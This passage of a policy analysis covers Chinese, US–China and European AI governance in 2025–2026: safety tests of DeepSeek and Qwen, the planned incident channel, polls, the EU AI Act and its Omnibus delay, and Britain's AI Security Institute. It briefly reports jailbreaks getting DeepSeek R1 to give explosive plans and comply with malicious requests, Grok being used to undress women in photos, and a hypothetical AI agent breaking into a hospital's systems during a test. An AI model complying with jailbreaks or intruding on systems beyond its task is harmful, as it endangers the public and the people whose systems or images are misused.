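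In September 2025, DeepSeek researchers described their R1 model in the journal *Nature* and rated its built-in safety as moderate, about the same as an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They acknowledged that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, could make R1 produce dangerous content such as plans for explosives. They said a separate filter made the company's own service safer. However, anyone can download R1 and run a private copy without the filter.

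In an American government test from the same month, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI safety institute, ran the test. It is not a neutral judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip sales to China. But its result is consistent with DeepSeek's own admission that jailbreaks worked.

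Alibaba published less about extreme risks. Its May 2025 report on the Qwen3 models compared their performance in areas such as mathematics, programming and languages, but included no tests of whether they could help someone build a weapon. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, gave Alibaba a D− for safety practices and DeepSeek a D, the same grade as the American companies Meta and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+.

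The most thorough Chinese testing of that period came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed member of CnAISDA. In July 2025 it published "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings, then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models against them. None crossed a red line. China had people who could test for frontier risks, but the laboratory couldn't make companies submit their models or act on the results. Companies have since replaced the models used in all these tests, so the results are weak evidence about the safety of Chinese AI at the end of 2026.

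### Explanations for official concern

Some observers think Beijing's concern about AI is sincere and growing, while others think it mainly serves diplomacy and China's standing abroad. Singer and colleagues believe the experts behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried, but that the government supports the association largely because it wants to take part in global discussions. CnAISDA's international role and its launch in Paris support this view. Diplomacy and standing are a weaker explanation for Yao's warnings inside China and Xi's remarks to the Politburo, though a leader can worry about a danger and still put growth first.

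Chinese officials also have a reason to suspect that calls for a slowdown are meant to hold China back, since stopping every company today would preserve the American lead. Washington already cites security when it limits sales of advanced chips to China. On 13 November 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked visiting American political and business representatives for more cooperation on AI, and also opposed the excessive use of security and politics as reasons to restrict exchanges, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). His complaint fits this suspicion, but it was about restrictions in general, not an AI slowdown.

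China would negotiate differently under each of these explanations. A government that mainly feared an AI disaster would want specific obligations, and would accept some that cost its own companies money. One that mainly wanted status would care most about meetings, equal treatment and joint statements. One that mainly suspected a trap would agree to communicate in a crisis but resist limits on development. China's talks with the United States in late 2026 offer a first test.

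### The US–China AI dialogue

China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports. Because the same officials handle tariffs, either side can easily trade progress on AI safety for something unrelated.

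At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry called them the "China-US AI Dialogue". The two governments otherwise described the agreement in similar terms, according to the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

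The Chinese side seems to have had fairly specific ideas for the next meeting. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators. It proposes that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side failed to report. A government that took the danger seriously would be expected to propose such duties. But the commentary also calls for China to participate fully and for more countries to be heard, which fits the search for standing just as well. The commentary does not commit either government to anything, and the official statements included no deadlines or penalties.

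An incident channel would depend on several people acting quickly. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. The company has to notice and tell the US government. American officials have to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to report, and Chinese officials have to believe it was an accident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. They would also need an agreed threshold for reporting and technical staff at each end. Without reporting rules, the officials using a hotline could all be unaware of an incident.

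Companies and governments also have reasons to keep quiet, because a report might reveal how a company's most advanced agents work or which of a country's systems are easy to enter. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, sees the competition as an obstacle because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He doubts that the current relationship allows for much more than the September summit produced, though he thinks the talks could help each government understand the risks.

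The next summit, in Shenzhen, took place three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Beijing threatened countermeasures but welcomed Trump warmly. The two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but made no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi's decision to keep talking is consistent with real concern about AI. But the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued that China also needed Trump's goodwill to stop further export controls, and that alone could explain the welcome.

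The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, a result he considered important, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's own account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that principle to conventional war.

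How much the agreement between Trump and Xi would extend human control of military AI depends on details that neither government has published. A human would be involved if an officer had to confirm each strike, but also if one commander approved an operation in the morning and let AI choose a thousand targets during the day. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither side has explained how anyone would check compliance.

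Officials were preparing the promised meeting of the AI dialogue separately from the Shenzhen talks. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. The magazine still listed the meeting as due that month, and United Daily News gives the date as 27 November. It isn't clear whether the officials met that day.

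Even a successful meeting would not establish why Beijing voices concern. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would require little of either country. The United States wasn't asking China to slow down, and on the day of the Shenzhen summit Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi could therefore call for cooperation without saying which limits he would accept. A Chinese law requiring DeepSeek and Alibaba to report dangerous behavior in unreleased models would be much stronger evidence of concern, because China could pass it without waiting for Washington and it would burden China's own companies.

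## Europe: public opinion and the delayed AI Act

People in continental Europe are less negative about AI than Americans are. In 2026 the polling company Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of continental Europeans, according to a column in the online magazine Social Europe. The European Union does, however, have a binding law that makes developers of frontier AI assess and reduce the dangers of their models, and neither China nor the United States has passed one at the national level. This is a large part of why people contrast a cautious Europe with a bold America.

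The column doesn't give the question's wording or the interview dates, but another pollster found the same split. When YouGov surveyed nine countries in August 2025, only 25% to 28% of people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia thought AI would bring more benefits than drawbacks. The share was 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain.

### Why the continent is less negative

Continental Europeans may have seen less harm from AI so far. In Mandate's survey, 63% of Americans said a data center next door would be bad news, about two to three times the share in the European countries. The Social Europe column argues that the job losses people blame on AI have not yet reached the continent.

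YouGov's results on jobs support this explanation. YouGov asked how AI had affected job security so far. The share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones was −56 in Britain, +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. Yet in all nine countries, the most common expectation was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. Many Italians and Spaniards seem to expect job losses that they haven't yet noticed.

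The column's other explanation is that continental Europeans haven't made up their minds. In Mandate's poll, between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know, but the column gives no equivalent figure for Americans or Britons. In YouGov's poll, between 33% and 40% of people in each of the nine countries were neither positive nor negative about AI. Indecision therefore probably explains little of the gap in attitudes.

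Opinion also varies within the continent. Spaniards were the most positive about AI of the nine publics YouGov surveyed. In a Mandate survey, 65% of Spaniards said they used a chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons. In a 2026 Pew survey, 39% of adults in Hungary were more concerned than excited about AI, a larger share than before (Horváth, 2026, *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*). Earlier, between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, according to Stanford HAI.

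Political leaning is less closely tied to views of AI in continental Europe than in the English-speaking countries. Up to 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain told Mandate that AI was harmful, while progressive voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers. Women were more negative than men in all nine countries. The column suggests that this is partly because deepfakes and online harassment mostly target women.

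### Support for a pause

The gap between Americans and Europeans nearly disappears when pollsters ask whether to pause AI development. From 13 to 15 September 2026, the research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 adults for Politico in each of six countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain) on whether to pause or continue it. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. In Politico's results, 48% of US adults supported a pause and 31% supported continuing.

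The stated margin of error is 2.2 points per country, so the margin on the difference between two countries is 3.1 points. The gap between Americans and Germans is just within that margin. Germans who see little harm from AI today evidently support a pause almost as often as Americans do.

About half of respondents supported a pause, though Digi24 describes this as a majority. The wording may also have raised support, because the pause option included the claim that AI was already good enough. Someone who was content with today's chatbots could therefore choose it without fearing AI. The poll took place days after Jacob Coxon's warning and immediately after Dario Amodei's essay, when the case for slowing down was widely covered in the news.

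In the same poll, between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax. On average, 12% thought AI would almost certainly do so, and about 26% called the risk moderate. A middle option such as "moderate" attracts people who have no firm opinion. Among Americans, the share falls from 63% to 37% when "moderate" answers are excluded.

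A year earlier, 9% to 16% of people in YouGov's nine countries put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. The apparent fourfold rise since then isn't a reliable measure of growing fear, because YouGov asked people to choose three dangers, while Public First asked about AI alone. Neither question separates loss of control from misuse, so both are poor measures of how many Europeans fear AI that people can't stop.

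Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American policy group, called the results a classic technology panic. He pointed out that in every country except Spain, at least a third of people had rarely or never used AI, and he expected fear to ease as people gained experience with it. His explanation fits the Spanish results well, but in the United States, overall concern didn't fall even though ChatGPT use more than doubled after 2023.

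In Britain and Canada, 53% of respondents were willing to fall behind other countries in AI if that meant putting safety first. But almost half of 2024 Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

### What Europeans ask of the EU

In a survey for the European Parliament by Eurobarometer, the EU's polling program, 68% of Europeans were worried about fake content made with AI, about as many as worried about terrorism (67%) or cyberattacks from outside the EU (66%), according to Prompt Media's *Siguranța, securitatea și costul vieții, principalele îngrijorări ale europenilor* (2026). When asked what Parliament should deal with first, however, 41% chose prices and the cost of living and 35% chose the economy and jobs.

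Europeans also want their own technology industry. In another Eurobarometer survey, *Digital Decade 2026*, 80% thought it was important for the EU to become a world leader in technological innovation and infrastructure, and 82% wanted the EU to depend less on technology from outside it. A smaller majority (58%) said they would switch to a European provider of digital services even if it cost more. In Greece, where concern about AI is among the highest in the EU, 94% wanted stricter AI regulation, according to HuffPost Greece.

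Both sides of the argument over EU rules can therefore claim public support. As in the American polls, most people endorse both safety and leadership when they aren't asked to choose between them.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do:

- It bans some uses, such as social scoring and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
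- High-risk uses carry the heaviest duties. They include hiring, grading students, assessing credit and some police work, along with AI that keeps products such as medical devices or lifts safe.
- Some systems only have to be open about what they are. A chatbot's provider, for example, has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.
- Most other uses, such as spam filters, carry almost no duties.

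Under the high-risk rules, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to look for errors and bias, keep technical records, and design the software so that a person can overrule it. It would then declare that the software meets the rules and give it a CE mark, the same mark that toys and electrical appliances carry. For hiring software, the company can assess compliance itself.

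National authorities enforce most of this. Each member state must name at least one authority to oversee the bodies that certify products and at least one to check products on the market, according to Országgyűlés Hivatala's *A mesterséges intelligencia rendelet végrehajtása* (2025), a briefing from the Hungarian parliament. A competition authority could take on the work. National enforcement may suit the public, since people in Pew's 2025 survey tended to trust their own country to regulate AI more than they trusted the EU, according to Combs's *AI anxiety* (2025).

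General-purpose models have separate rules because nobody can predict how people will use them. Every developer has to document its models and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

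A code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. It lists four dangers for them to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind developers whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral signed, while Meta refused.

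The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or withdraw it from the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. By contrast, a company that breaks the White House accord faces no legal penalty.

The Act is weaker on what happens inside a company before release, because it largely exempts research and testing of products not yet on the market. Signatories to the code are supposed to assess risks throughout a model's life, but an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test, would still be a difficult first case for the Commission.

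### The Omnibus

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were to take effect in August 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus came into force six days before that deadline and postponed them.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
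| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that European standards bodies were late in turning the Act's general demands, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into technical specifications that companies could follow. Without these standards, a small company would have had to guess what the law required, even if it paid lawyers for advice. Several governments were also slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act.

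This is a good argument for some delay, but the delay also extends an exemption to more systems. Under the Act's transitional rules, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their makers change the design significantly. Hiring software that goes on sale in mid-2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, when under the original date it would have had to comply from the start.

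The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which cover everyday uses of AI such as hiring, and left the rules for frontier models on schedule. This may be because thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers would have had to comply with the high-risk rules, while the strictest rules for general-purpose models affect a handful of developers, most of them American. The duties for those developers had also applied for almost a year, so suspending them would have been harder to justify. The delay therefore doesn't necessarily mean that EU leaders had become more worried about catastrophe than about unfair hiring.

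### Who wanted the delay

European governments began trying to soften the Act before it had passed. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct that companies would write for themselves. France and Germany each had an AI start-up to protect (Mistral and Aleph Alpha, respectively). The European Parliament insisted on binding rules and largely got them.

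The mood changed after Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's economy in September 2024. He argued that the EU was falling behind the United States mostly because of its weakness in technology, and that complicated rules were part of the problem. The Commission made competitiveness a central goal of its new term. American officials also pressed for lighter regulation. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

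In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. That September, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules. In November the French and German governments backed a one-year delay, and the next day the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months.

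The sequence of events strongly suggests that lobbying influenced the Commission, although the missing standards would have caused problems even if no company had complained. Companies' opposition could be selective. In July 2025, Mistral both asked for a pause and signed the code for general-purpose models.

Many groups and politicians opposed the delay, but they had less to offer a government worried about growth. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions called the Commission's plans, which also covered privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Socialist, liberal and Green members of the European Parliament also objected, arguing that the postponed rules protected people from harms that were already happening, such as biased decisions about jobs and loans, and that changing the law just before the deadline punished companies that had prepared for it.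 Parliament still approved the Omnibus, with the ban on intimate images added.

Scientists had more success with the rules for frontier models. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups of independent experts that drafted the code of practice, which helps explain why the code covers loss of control.

Seven weeks after the Omnibus came into force, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen supported the AI companies' calls to slow down. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she told the European Parliament, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). She promised to invite the main companies for talks and to work on testing with partners such as Canada and Britain.

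Supporting slower development of the most advanced AI models is compatible with delaying rules for hiring software, since the two concern different dangers. But a slowdown would hurt Europe less than the United States. Apart from Mistral, the EU has almost no developers of such models, and a pause in California could give Mistral time to catch up. Von der Leyen may be sincere, but her speech is weaker evidence of European priorities than the Omnibus, which was about costs to Europe's own companies. By December the EU was considering looser AI rules again, according to Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026).

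Polls on regulation in general don't measure support for the delay. Someone who wants stricter rules might still give companies another year to prepare, particularly if the pollster mentioned the missing standards. Pollsters would learn more by naming the delay, giving the main reason on each side, and asking separately about hiring software and frontier models.

### Britain

Britain left the EU before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and it has no equivalent law. It relies on existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, to apply existing law to AI. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its technical specialists test advanced models, often before release. They check whether the models could help with weapons or hacking, and look for signs that people could lose control of them.

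The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. Companies cooperate because they want its expertise or its good opinion, and perhaps because they prefer voluntary tests to compulsory ones. If the institute found a model dangerous, it could warn the company and ministers but not block the release. The Commission, by contrast, has strong legal powers but much less experience of testing.

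The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which can't force the government to introduce a bill, called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Its main concern was human rights, so the law it wants would cover much more than frontier models.

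British ministers have had reasons to wait. They want AI companies to invest in the country, and a law stricter than America's might discourage investment or annoy Washington. A bill drafted in 2024 might also have been out of date by 2026. These concerns are reasonable, but they would apply in any year, and a short bill that made the institute's tests compulsory would age better than detailed technical rules.

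The British public would probably support a bill. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, asked people to choose between protection and economic opportunity on six issues. They chose regulation by between three to one and seven to one on independent oversight, copyright, child safety and digital sovereignty. Answers on digital identity and access to health service data were close to evenly split, so Britons don't choose caution automatically. The report's claim that opinion on AI increasingly shapes how people vote needs stronger evidence, such as a question asking voters to weigh AI against other issues. Worry was still growing that autumn, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

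### Public fear and the habit of regulating products

If public fear produced AI laws, Britain and the United States should have the strictest ones.

| Place | AI's effects already negative (Mandate) | Support a pause (Politico) | Binding law on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 48% | In some states, but not federal |
| Britain | 46% | 51% | None |
| Continental Europe | 35% | 45% in Germany | EU AI Act |

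The United States, China and Europe are too few cases to establish a general rule, and American states have responded to public concern when Congress hasn't. But the history of the AI Act also suggests that fear had little to do with its origins. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released, when probably few Europeans had strong feelings about AI.

The AI Act's design comes from product law. Since the 1980s the EU has regulated goods by setting essential requirements, leaving the details to standards bodies, and letting any product with a CE mark circulate freely among member states. The Commission applied the same method to AI, partly to stop each country from writing its own rules. In effect the EU passed a form of preemption with safety duties attached, while Congress has failed to pass preemption.

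Fear had more influence on the rules for general-purpose models, though it was mostly fear among experts and politicians. Governments and Parliament added these rules to the original proposal in 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread and prominent scientists began to warn of catastrophe. The Act also mentions loss of control, which a law about toys or lifts would have no reason to cover.

Habit and public opinion are also hard to separate completely. Germans are less concerned about AI than most of the publics Pew surveyed, yet they had one of the strongest preferences for safety over innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. People can want a product checked without being afraid of it, and Europeans who are used to such checks may worry less because they assume someone is doing them. If so, strict regulation could be one reason Europeans are calm about AI, and the Omnibus could gradually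 make them more worried.

Public anger probably had its most direct effect on the EU's ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people. In early 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, got it to undress women in photographs, which caused an outcry across Europe. By the end of July the EU had banned such systems, in the same law that gave makers of hiring software another 16 months to comply with the AI Act.
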